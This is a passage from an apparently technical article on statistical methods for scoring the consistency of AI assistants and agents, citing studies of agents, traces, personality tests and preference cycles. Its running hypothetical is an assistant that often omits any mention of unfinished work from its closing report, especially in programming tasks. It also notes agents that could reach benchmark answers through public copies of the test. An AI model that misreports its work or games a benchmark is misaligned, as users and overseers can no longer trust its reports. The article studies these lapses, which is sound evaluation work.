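|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Assistant B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The calculation for B assumes that each round of runs has five of the ten silences, which makes chance agreement 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90. Alpha gives almost the same values, 0.80 and −0.05. When nearly all answers are alike, kappa's denominator is also small, so a few runs can change the result a lot. If two of B's ten differing tasks had matched instead, one with two disclosures and one with two silences, kappa would have risen to 0.16. If B had disclosed every time, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.

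Kappa shows that B's lapses don't recur on the same tasks, so knowing that one run was silent doesn't help predict the other. This is useful to a developer looking for the cause of the lapses, but kappa is a poor measure of whether users will get the same behaviour. For a behaviour that should nearly always occur, evaluators should report the disclosure rate and the plain agreement next to any kappa or alpha.

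A fixed chance level avoids the instability. Corrected outcome consistency is a chance-corrected score with a fixed coin-flip baseline of 0.50: (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. For m equally likely answers, the baseline would be 1/m.

### Free text and automated judges

Closing messages are free text, so two are rarely identical. Perrier and Bennett adapt pairwise agreement by counting two outputs as consistent when the distance between them is below a threshold. The distance could be the number of differing characters or the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

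The consistency score depends on the threshold. Suppose the assistant's six pairs of disclosing messages lie 0.08, 0.12, 0.14, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.27 apart, and the silent message lies 0.16, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.31 from the others. A threshold of 0.15 gives a score of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.35 gives 1.00. A threshold of 0.23 gives 0.60, which matches the earlier score only by coincidence, because two of the six pairs below the threshold include the silent message. "I reviewed 12 of the 12 files" and "I reviewed 11 of the 12 files" are nearly the same text, but only the second reports a gap. It is usually better to label each message by the rule first (disclosed or not) and then measure how often the labels agree. Perrier and Bennett also allow for a model that checks whether two outputs contradict each other, which is closer to this approach.

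Large tests need an automated judge to sort the messages, and its mistakes affect the score. If the judge mislabels 10% of messages at random, an assistant that always discloses appears to disclose 90% of the time. Its pairwise agreement falls from 1 to 0.82, and its outcome consistency falls to 0.64. In general, random mislabelling at a rate e multiplies outcome consistency by (1 − 2e)².

Errors that follow a pattern can instead make an assistant look more consistent than it is. If an assistant alternates between a clear admission and "I focused on the main files", a judge that always accepts the vague phrase as an admission will score it as perfectly consistent. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents in industrial maintenance, has its judge score each attempt five times and averages the results, which reduces random error but doesn't correct a steady misreading.

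To measure the judge's error rates, people should label a random sample of messages without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include at least a few dozen messages of the rarer kind. The labels then give the share of real disclosures that the judge recognises and the share of messages without disclosure that it wrongly counts as disclosing. If those rates are 90% and 5%, and the judge finds disclosure in 73% of all messages, the corrected disclosure rate is (0.73 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80. This correction works for averages over many runs but is far too noisy for five runs of one task.

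For a consistency score, the evaluator should also have people label pairs of messages from the same context as alike or different, then count how often the judge disagrees with their labels. Scoring the same messages twice with the judge shows how much of the apparent variation comes from the judge itself.

### Scoring sequences of actions

Two runs of an agent can end the same way after very different steps, which matters to anyone who has to audit the agent or undo its work. Rabanser and colleagues compare the steps in two ways. Three short runs can illustrate both.

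| Run | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | list, open, search, open, write |
| 2 | list, search, open, open, write |
| 3 | list, open, open, open, write |

The action-mix score does not depend on the order of actions. The evaluator turns each run into proportions, so run 1 is 20% list, 40% open, 20% search and 20% write. The Jensen-Shannon divergence of two runs is the entropy of their averaged proportions minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs with no action in common. Runs 1 and 2 have a divergence of 0. Run 3 replaces the search with another open, and its divergence from either of the others is 1.76 − 1.65 ≈ 0.11. The score is one minus the average divergence over the three pairs, which is 0.92.

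The action-order score uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The distance between each pair of runs is divided by the length of the longer sequence. Runs 1 and 2 are two edits apart (2/5 = 0.40), and run 3 is one edit from each of them (1/5 = 0.20). The score is one minus the average of the three results, or 0.73.

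Rabanser and colleagues also score how much the cost, time and number of calls to outside services vary between runs. They divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, average the results and convert that average to a score with an exponential function. An average of 20% scores 0.82, and an average of 50% scores 0.61.

### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues applied these scores to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Each task has a definite answer or a required final state of the database, so the consistency scores depend on the answer key rather than an automated judge. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so only 26 remained. The team also found and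 blocked three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers, including copies of the test on public websites.

| Score | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Action mix | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource use | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |

With five runs per task, the small-sample correction lowers the range of outcome consistency scores to 0.44–0.84. At these scores, two attempts at the same task had the same outcome about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent.

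Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs, although they didn't test this explanation. An agent's accuracy also limits how low its outcome consistency can be. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of the tasks and scored 0.80, partly because failing a task every time counts as consistent. At that success rate no agent can score below (2 × 0.167 − 1)² = 0.44, while an agent that solves half of its tasks can score as low as 0.

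Rabanser and colleagues call the agents' tendency to repeat their actions but not the order "what but not when". All 15 agents scored lower on order than on mix, by 0.09 to 0.19. But under these formulas the order score can never exceed the mix score, because any difference in the mix increases the edit distance by at least as much, and a change of order increases the edit distance without affecting the mix. Only the size of the gap is therefore evidence about the agents. To interpret it, an evaluator could shuffle the actions within each run and calculate the edit distances again. If the real sequences are no closer to each other than the shuffled ones, the agent has no stable order.

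### Rewording tasks and questions

For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is the accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Agents coped well with simulated technical faults and changed data formats, but differed more in how well they handled rewording. Most of the recent models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead to an entirely different search.

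This ratio doesn't measure whether an agent gets the same result on each task. An agent that solves only tasks 1 to 50 in the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 in the new wording gets a perfect 1.00, although rewording changed the outcome of every task. Capping the ratio at 1.00 also pulls the average down slightly, because lucky results on the reworded tasks can't offset unlucky ones. To check whether the same request gets the same treatment, an evaluator has to compare the results task by task.

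*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, published in July 2026, calculates the modal share over the variants of each question. It covers models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. Three of its six question sets are on factual topics, such as school science, and the other three are on beliefs or values, such as items from the World Values Survey.

| Change to the prompt | Factual | Belief | Gap |
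|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Averaged over the seven kinds of change, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. Excluding changes to the order of the options raises these averages to 0.91 and 0.86 and shrinks the difference between them from 0.062 to 0.046. Models were almost as consistent on belief questions as on factual ones when only synonyms or spelling changed, but the gap was large when the options were reordered or the layout changed. A model surveyed about its political views in one fixed format could therefore give stable answers when the questions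 are paraphrased but different answers when the options are reordered.

When the order of answer options changes, the evaluator must translate each letter back into the option it stood for, because a model that still agrees has to change its letter when "agree" moves from A to D. The study tracked the correct answer through the shuffles for questions that had one, but belief questions don't. Even if answers to the belief questions were not translated, that could not explain the whole effect, because the score for factual questions was also very low.

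Modal share also depends on the number of variants. A model that picks at random among four options has an average modal share of 0.625 with two variants, and the average approaches 0.25 as variants are added. A kind of change with many variants can therefore look more disruptive than one with few. Using the same number of variants for each kind of change avoids this problem. So does using pairwise agreement, which averages 0.25 for random picks with any number of variants.

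## Scoring behaviour across different tasks and situations

Correct reports on a file review and a travel booking have few words in common, so an evaluator can't score consistency across tasks by matching answers. The evaluator can instead label whether each run followed a given rule, then compare how often the system follows it in each situation. Personality psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people, and some of their methods also work for models. A newer method compares logs of agents' actions.

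Suppose the assistant leaves work unfinished in four kinds of task and has these disclosure rates:

| Situation | Disclosure rate | Difference from the mean | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File review | 0.95 | +0.20 | 0.0475 |
| Travel booking | 0.90 | +0.15 | 0.0900 |
| Spreadsheet clean-up | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.1275 |
| Programming | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.2100 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1188 |

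An assistant that discloses in 75% of runs in every situation has the same mean, but its developer has no particular situation to fix first.

### Splitting the variance

For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, the total variance depends only on the overall rate. Here it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between situations is the average squared difference between each situation's rate and the overall rate, (0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.2025)/4 = 0.069. The other 0.119 is the average variance between runs in the same situation. About 37% of the variance (0.069/0.1875) is therefore between situations, compared with none for the uniform assistant.

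Most of that 37% comes from programming. Without it, the mean is 0.90 and only 2% of the variance lies between the three remaining situations. An evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each situation with the percentage.

Variance between runs can be large. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They varied the information, time limit, model and other settings to make 432 configurations, and ran each one five times per task. On the three tasks for which they could calculate a comparable score, about 54% of the variance among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration. If they had run each configuration only once, one could easily have looked better than the rest by luck.

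### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between groups. It is also the expected correlation between two runs from the same group. A high value can be good or bad, depending on what the groups are.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the ICC to measure how reliably agents repeat their results. Their groups are questions, and most agents attempted each question 64 times. They treat 0.75 or more as good and anything under 0.50 as poor, because a high value means repeated attempts at a question tend to agree. On this scale the assistant's 0.37 is poor and the uniform assistant's 0 is the worst possible score. An assistant that always discloses in three situations and never in programming would score a perfect 1. An evaluator who wants the same behaviour in every situation would rank these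 three assistants in almost the opposite order.

The ICC can mislead even as a measure of repeatability, because it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. On the hardest level of GAIA, the set of web and file questions that Rabanser and colleagues also used, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly and had an ICC of 0.304. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly and had an ICC of 0.629, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as a large gain in consistency. But their variance figures imply that two attempts by GPT-4o at the same question had the same outcome about 91% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed almost every question, which left little variance between questions. Kappa has the same weakness when nearly all answers are alike.

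Like most consistency scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is too high when there are few runs. On GAIA's easiest level, GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.561 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between questions from each question's average result. Noise in those averages inflates that variance by the within-question variance divided by the number of runs, which accounts for most of the drop.

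An evaluator can subtract this amount. Suppose the four rates in the table come from 20 runs each, and the evaluator wants to estimate the ICC for a wider population of situations. Dividing the sum of squared differences by 3 instead of 4, as is usual for a sample, gives a variance between situations of 0.092. The corresponding estimate of the variance between runs is 0.125. Subtracting 0.125/20 from 0.092 leaves 0.085, so the ICC is 0.085/(0.085 + 0.125), or about 0.41.

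### Resampling by task

The uncertainty in the assistant's mean of 0.75 depends on whether the evaluator is generalising beyond the four situations tested. For those four alone, the standard error from 80 runs is 0.039. For unfinished tasks in general, it is 0.15, because the evaluator sampled only four situations and one was very different from the others. A 95% interval would then run from about 0.27 to the maximum of 1, so the evaluator can conclude very little about a fifth situation. Treating all 80 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.048, which is wrong in both cases.

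Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related results within a group. He recalculated the errors for several public tests. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one for a set of school mathematics problems translated into many languages, and 3.05 times for a set with many questions about each reading passage.

Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that treats every run as independent, although elsewhere they advise working with question averages. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, the formula would produce a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Their reported margin is about 8.7 points, which matches a calculation based on question averages.

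Resampling by task, also called a clustered bootstrap, can estimate the uncertainty in almost any score, including those with no simple formula for the error. With 50 tasks of five runs each, the evaluator draws 50 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of every task drawn, and recalculates the score. The evaluator does this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores gives the 95% confidence interval. The method needs a reasonable number of tasks, and four are too few.

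### Choosing the number of tasks and repeats

For a fixed number of runs, more tasks with fewer repeats nearly always give a more precise mean. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the mean by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

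Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get cleaner results. In a simple test with one-word answers and rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero moves every rate to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. If the assistant's rates shifted in the same way, it would always disclose in three situations and never in programming, and all of its variance would lie between situations. Evaluators should therefore use the product's temperature.

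Generalizability theory extends variance splitting to several sources at once, called facets, such as tasks, wordings and repeats. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats writing tasks and raters as random samples from larger sets, because its results are meant to apply beyond those in the study. The evaluator first estimates how much variance each facet contributes, then predicts the error for untested designs.

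Suppose a pilot test of the assistant finds a variance of 0.060 between tasks and 0.005 between wordings. Particular combinations of task and wording add 0.0225, and repeated runs add 0.100. With N tasks, V wordings and R repeats, the variance of the mean is

0.060/N + 0.005/V + 0.0225/(N × V) + 0.100/(N × V × R).

| Design (400 runs each) | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks × 4 wordings × 10 repeats | 0.090 |
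| 50 tasks × 4 wordings × 2 repeats | 0.053 |
| 50 tasks × 8 wordings × 1 repeat | 0.046 |

Adding tasks brings the first improvement. With 50 tasks, the wordings become the largest source of error, even though they vary little, because every task uses the same four wordings. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing which brands models recommend, replaced an ICC with this kind of analysis because the ICC alone could not show whether an audit needed more repeats or more models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that the pilot vary whatever varies in real use.

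The theory also provides a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how far differences in average scores reflect lasting differences between the systems rather than the choice of tests. A value of 1 means they reflect only lasting differences. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated the coefficient for six models on four safety benchmarks, including tests of social bias and of whether models tell users what they want to hear. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is too wide to show whether a combined safety score is nearly useless or quite reliable, so Gringras argues against using such a score to decide whether to release a model.

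### Comparing two situations

An evaluator may want to know whether the assistant really discloses less often in spreadsheet work (0.85) than in file review (0.95). A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none and to require an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real one. The number of runs per situation is then approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

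where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For the two rates this is 7.84 × 0.175/0.01, or 137, and a slightly different version of the formula gives 140. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a calculation of this kind, with a simulation for cases in which the formula's assumptions fail.

With only 20 runs per situation, an evaluator would detect the difference less than one time in five. Distinguishing spreadsheet work from programming takes far fewer runs because the gap is 0.55. The formula gives nine runs, although it is only a rough guide for samples this small.

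The 140 runs must be independent, which in practice means using a different task for each. If the evaluator runs each task seven times and the ICC between tasks of the same kind is 0.2, the total must be 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 times as large, or about 300 runs per situation. Testing all six pairs of situations also increases the risk of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the six tests solves this but raises the number of independent runs needed from 140 to about 210.

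### The person–situation debate

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality traits predict behaviour poorly. When researchers measured the same trait in two different situations, such as honesty in a game and in an exam, the correlation between people's scores was rarely above 0.30. Later experiments suggested that trivial circumstances can affect moral behaviour. For example, people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw and colleagues point out that many moral benchmarks for language models assume that models have the kind of stable values this research called into question.

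Mischel's correlations compare people with one another, so the equivalent for AI needs several models. Suppose three models disclose in 95%, 80% and 65% of file reviews, and in 60%, 45% and 30% of programming tasks. The correlation is 1 because the models keep the same order and spacing, even though each model's disclosure rate is 35 percentage points lower in programming. A high correlation therefore shows that a test in one situation can rank models for another, but not that any model behaves the same way in both.

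In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that single observations of behaviour are too noisy to reveal a trait, and that correlations rise when researchers average over many occasions. Models show the same effect. Suppose many models have disclosure rates with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and each model's true rate is the same in two situations. With one run per situation, the correlation between situations would be 0.12 (0.0225/0.1875). Averaging 20 runs per situation would raise it to 0.73. A low correlation based on single runs is therefore weak evidence that behaviour depends on the situation.

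However, averaging over more programming runs makes the estimate of the assistant's 0.30 rate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.95. An average over many kinds of task predicts the average over other tasks well, but it can predict a single situation badly. For example, an average that includes travel bookings is of little use to someone who only writes programs.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that people's behaviour varies between situations in a stable pattern. One child may be aggressive when adults give warnings but not when other children tease, while another child does the reverse. These patterns are called if–then profiles. The assistant's profile would be that it usually omits the notice if the task is programming and usually includes it otherwise.

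To check that a profile is stable, an evaluator can split the runs in half and compare the two halves.

| | File review | Travel booking | Spreadsheet clean-up | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 runs | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Next 50 runs | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The two profiles have a correlation above 0.99, mostly because programming is so low in both. The order of the other three is much less certain. The two halves should also contain different tasks, since one unusual programming task that appeared in both could produce the whole pattern. A stable profile lets users and developers predict the assistant's behaviour, but the assistant still breaks a rule that requires disclosure in every situation.

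Later theories of personality combine these ideas. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) summarises them in the equation Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where behaviour (Y) is the sum of a stable level (τ), a response to the situation (s(X)) and noise (ε). For the assistant, the stable level is 0.75, the responses to the four situations are the differences in the opening table, and the noise is the variation between runs. In people, most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person over time. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites typical human ICCs of 0.20 to 0.40. These ICCs group measurements by person, so a low value means that situations and noise explain more of the variation than differences between people do.

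### Evidence for profiles in models

When several models face the same situations, an evaluator can separate a model's own profile from reactions that all the models share. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) did this with 74.9 million word ratings. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words for qualities such as morality, concreteness and emotional intensity, usually five times each. On average, differences between words that the models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the way particular models rated particular words accounted for another 16.9%. The rest was noise or a model's general tendency to rate high or low.

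The 16.9% corresponds to if–then profiles, and it ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for ratings of its association with men or women. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other qualities than from another model's ratings. But these ratings are of isolated words, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict any other behaviour.

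*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looked for similar patterns inside a model. It tested 1,200 questions on each of four topics and found that questions on the same topic produced similar internal activity. This evidence is limited because questions on the same topic also share vocabulary, and because the analysis used the topic labels to find the view of the data that best separated the topics.

### Personality tests in changing situations

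*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how a described situation affects models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. It used 12 situations, made up of six places, such as a bar or workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Prompts described these situations in sentences such as "You are in a busy social venue". The study also assigned models 243 different personalities, each combining low, medium or high levels of five traits, and included a setting with no assigned personality. It collected 39,240 records from four models and two agent systems.

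Repeated tests gave nearly the same scores when no situation was described. Describing a place shifted the scores by different amounts. On a scale with a maximum of 60, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 7 points higher on some traits in the bar, while GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. AutoGen, an agent system, also ran on GPT-4o-mini, but its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, so the harness may have mattered more than the model. Among the life events, divorce and unemployment changed the scores most.

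Yu and colleagues also conclude that places affect models less than they affect people. In their summary, they report average effects of 0.016 to 0.082 for models and 0.319 to 0.795 for people. This comparison is doubtful because the models' small averages are hard to reconcile with changes of 7 or 10 points, and because averaging can cancel a rise in one trait against a fall in another.

These situations are also imagined. A model told "You have recently experienced job loss" may answer as a person who had lost a job would. Its answers to such prompts only weakly predict what it does in real tasks.

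Conversation history is part of a model's situation, and it can make answers more consistent while also changing them. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a personality test with or without their earlier answers in the conversation. Without them, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer under three wordings of the answer options for only 11.67% of questions. With them, the figure rose to 70%, but the model's personality scores also changed greatly. A test within one conversation can therefore miss a large difference between conversations.

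Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the internal source of traits in one small open model with 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of high-trait and low-trait reactions to the same situation. They searched for internal features that were active for one kind of reaction and not the other. A feature for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the high-trait reactions and 31 of the low-trait ones. After a thorough rewording, the figures were 349 and 20. The feature for neuroticism was less robust. The difference between its high-trait and low-trait counts fell from 274 to 151 after the rewording.

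Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model's advice towards or away from the trait across a separate set of situations. This shows that a single internal feature can influence behaviour in many contexts, but it can't replace a measurement like the one in the opening table of how consistently the model behaves when nobody intervenes.

### Comparing execution traces

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) proposes a score called the Behavioral Consistency Metric. It compares execution traces, the logs of each step an agent takes, and requires no rule about the right behaviour.

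The calculation first turns each trace into 12 numbers. Six describe the messages: how many there are, their average and maximum length, how varied they are, what share are distinct, and the length of the longest run of identical messages. The other six are the shares of steps in which the agent searches for files, views them, edits them, runs tests, encounters an error, or switches from one kind of action to another.

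Next, a statistical model learns to predict from these numbers whether the agent solved the task. Each prediction comes from a version of the model trained without that run. Given one successful and one failed run, the model ranks the successful one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A method called SHAP then calculates how much each of the 12 numbers raised or lowered the prediction for a trace. These 12 contributions form the trace's attribution vector. The final score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

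A smaller example with three contributions shows the calculation.

| Run | Steps | Errors | Edits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

For runs 1 and 2, the evaluator multiplies the matching entries and adds the products (0.12 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.16), then divides by the product of the vectors' lengths (0.46 × 0.37) to get a similarity of 0.93. Run 3 has a similarity of −0.87 with run 1 and −0.64 with run 2. The average of the three similarities is −0.19.

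Banerjee and Raichura applied the metric to 9,191 traces of programming tasks from six systems, all built on models from 2024 or early 2025. They calculated it over all of a system's traces, and separately within each task that had at least three attempts.

| System | Traces | Tasks solved | All traces | Within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
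| GPT-4o | 116 | 25% | 0.814 | 0.897 (only 4 tasks) |
| Llama 405B | 1,191 | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 2,000 | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 2,000 | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

GPT-4o and Llama 405B solved about the same share of tasks but had very different consistency scores. Each of the three Llama systems behaved much more similarly across repeats of the same task than across different tasks. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can be consistent within tasks without having a stable strategy across them.

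### Weaknesses of the trace score

The gap between the systems depends heavily on the attribution step. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 numbers directly on a common scale, the range of scores shrank from 0.07–0.83 to 0.28–0.54, and the Claude and GPT-4o systems no longer scored higher than the Llama systems as a group. They argue that the attribution vectors pick out the behaviour that matters for success. But they acknowledge that the predictor, which learned from all six systems together, may have learned to recognise which system produced a trace and used that system's success rate. An evaluator could test this by shuffling the success labels within each system and retraining the predictor. If the gap remained, it would not depend on which behaviour leads to success.

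The direction of a vector also depends on the predicted outcome, because the vector's entries add up to the difference between the prediction for that trace and the average prediction. Traces with good and bad predicted outcomes therefore tend to have opposing vectors, like runs 1 and 3 in the example. A system whose traces all have good predicted outcomes can score high even if its methods vary in ways that don't affect the prediction.

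Task difficulty may explain part of the gap between the two columns for the Llama systems. An agent that sensibly takes more steps on harder tasks will have dissimilar traces across tasks and similar ones within a task. The "all traces" column also includes pairs from the same task, while the "within tasks" column covers only tasks with at least three attempts. These different samples could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet unexpectedly scores lower within tasks than overall. A fairer comparison would use the same tasks for both columns and include only pairs from different tasks in the "all traces" column.

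The harness is another possible cause. All three Llama systems used SWE-agent, a harness for programming work, so Banerjee and Raichura can't separate its effect from that of the models. A harness can change message length, the available commands and the number of steps, all of which directly affect the 12 numbers. Wiedmann and colleagues show that such software can have a large effect. When they asked agents more and more strongly to verify their answers, the share of runs that checked against reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. Giving the agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled the share. An evaluator would need to run at least two models in each of at least two harnesses to separate the effects of model and harness.

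None of the 12 numbers records whether the closing message mentions unfinished work, so the metric can't show whether the assistant follows its rule. An evaluator could instead choose features related to the rule, such as the share of required files that the assistant opens and whether it compares that list with the request before it reports. Comparing those features directly would also avoid the success predictor and its problems.

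## Scoring how well choices and probabilities fit together

Suppose the assistant is running out of time and can finish only one of the three remaining parts of its task. An evaluator asks it to choose between them two at a time. It chooses writing the summary over checking the figures, checking the figures over tidying the tables, and tidying the tables over writing the summary. Each choice may be reasonable alone, but no ranking of the three parts is consistent with all three choices.

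Coherence is the degree to which choices or probabilities obey formal rules, such as the one this assistant broke. Evaluators can score it without an answer key, even where people disagree about the right choice or won't know the right forecast for years.

### Counting preference cycles

Choices are transitive if a system that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. If it picks C over A instead, the three choices form a preference cycle. The cycle rate is the share of three-option sets that contain a cycle. The three choices in a set can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so flipping a coin for every choice gives a rate of 25% on average.

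*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a different denominator. It scores only the sets in which two choices already form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because otherwise the remaining choice can't contradict them. Random choices fail half of these sets, so a published failure rate means little without the rate for random choices.

Noise also produces cycles. If a system picks its higher-ranked option with probability p in every pair, and the evaluator asks about each pair once, the chance of a cycle is

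p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p).

This is 21% for p = 0.7, 9% for p = 0.9 and about 1% for p = 0.99. A system's cycle rate can therefore fall because its choices become more decisive, even if its ranking stays the same. Asking about each pair several times and using the most common choice removes much of the noise, except for pairs that split almost evenly.

The order of the options also affects the cycle rate. Suppose a system always picks whichever option comes first. If the evaluator lists each pair alphabetically, the system's choices follow the alphabet and contain no cycles, but if the evaluator shuffles each pair, the cycle rate is 25%. Evaluators should therefore ask about every pair in both orders.

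### Fitting one ranking to many choices

A random-utility model allows for noise directly. It gives each option an average score, adds random noise each time, and predicts that the system will pick the option with the higher total. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the probability of picking A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

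Here μ is an option's average score, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ is the function that converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

Suppose the evaluator fits scores of 1.2 for the summary, 0.6 for the figures and 0 for the tables, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root of any two variances added together is then 1, so the model predicts that the assistant will pick the summary over the figures in 73% of runs, the figures over the tables also in 73%, and the summary over the tables in 88%.

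To test such a model, the evaluator fits it to some of the pairs and uses it to predict the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs for which the model predicts the more common choice. This measure is coarse, because if the assistant picks the summary over the tables in only 11 of 20 runs (55%), the prediction of 88% still counts as correct.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method to argue that language models develop value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they concentrated on pairs with similar scores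 and on outcomes they had compared less often.

The larger models had fewer cycles, with a rate below 1% for the largest, and the fitted scores predicted their held-out choices more accurately. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typos or relabelled the options. The larger models were also more decisive, which would reduce the cycle rate even if their rankings were no more orderly. But decisiveness alone can't produce a rate below 1%, because firm but arbitrary choices would still form cycles in a quarter of the sets.

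The handling of order is more debatable. GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and always chose the car over $1,000, but when the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit for a wide range of models. But a user sees the options in only one order and gets a definite answer that the other order would have reversed, so an evaluator should also report how often the order decided the answer.

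### Offering a neutral answer

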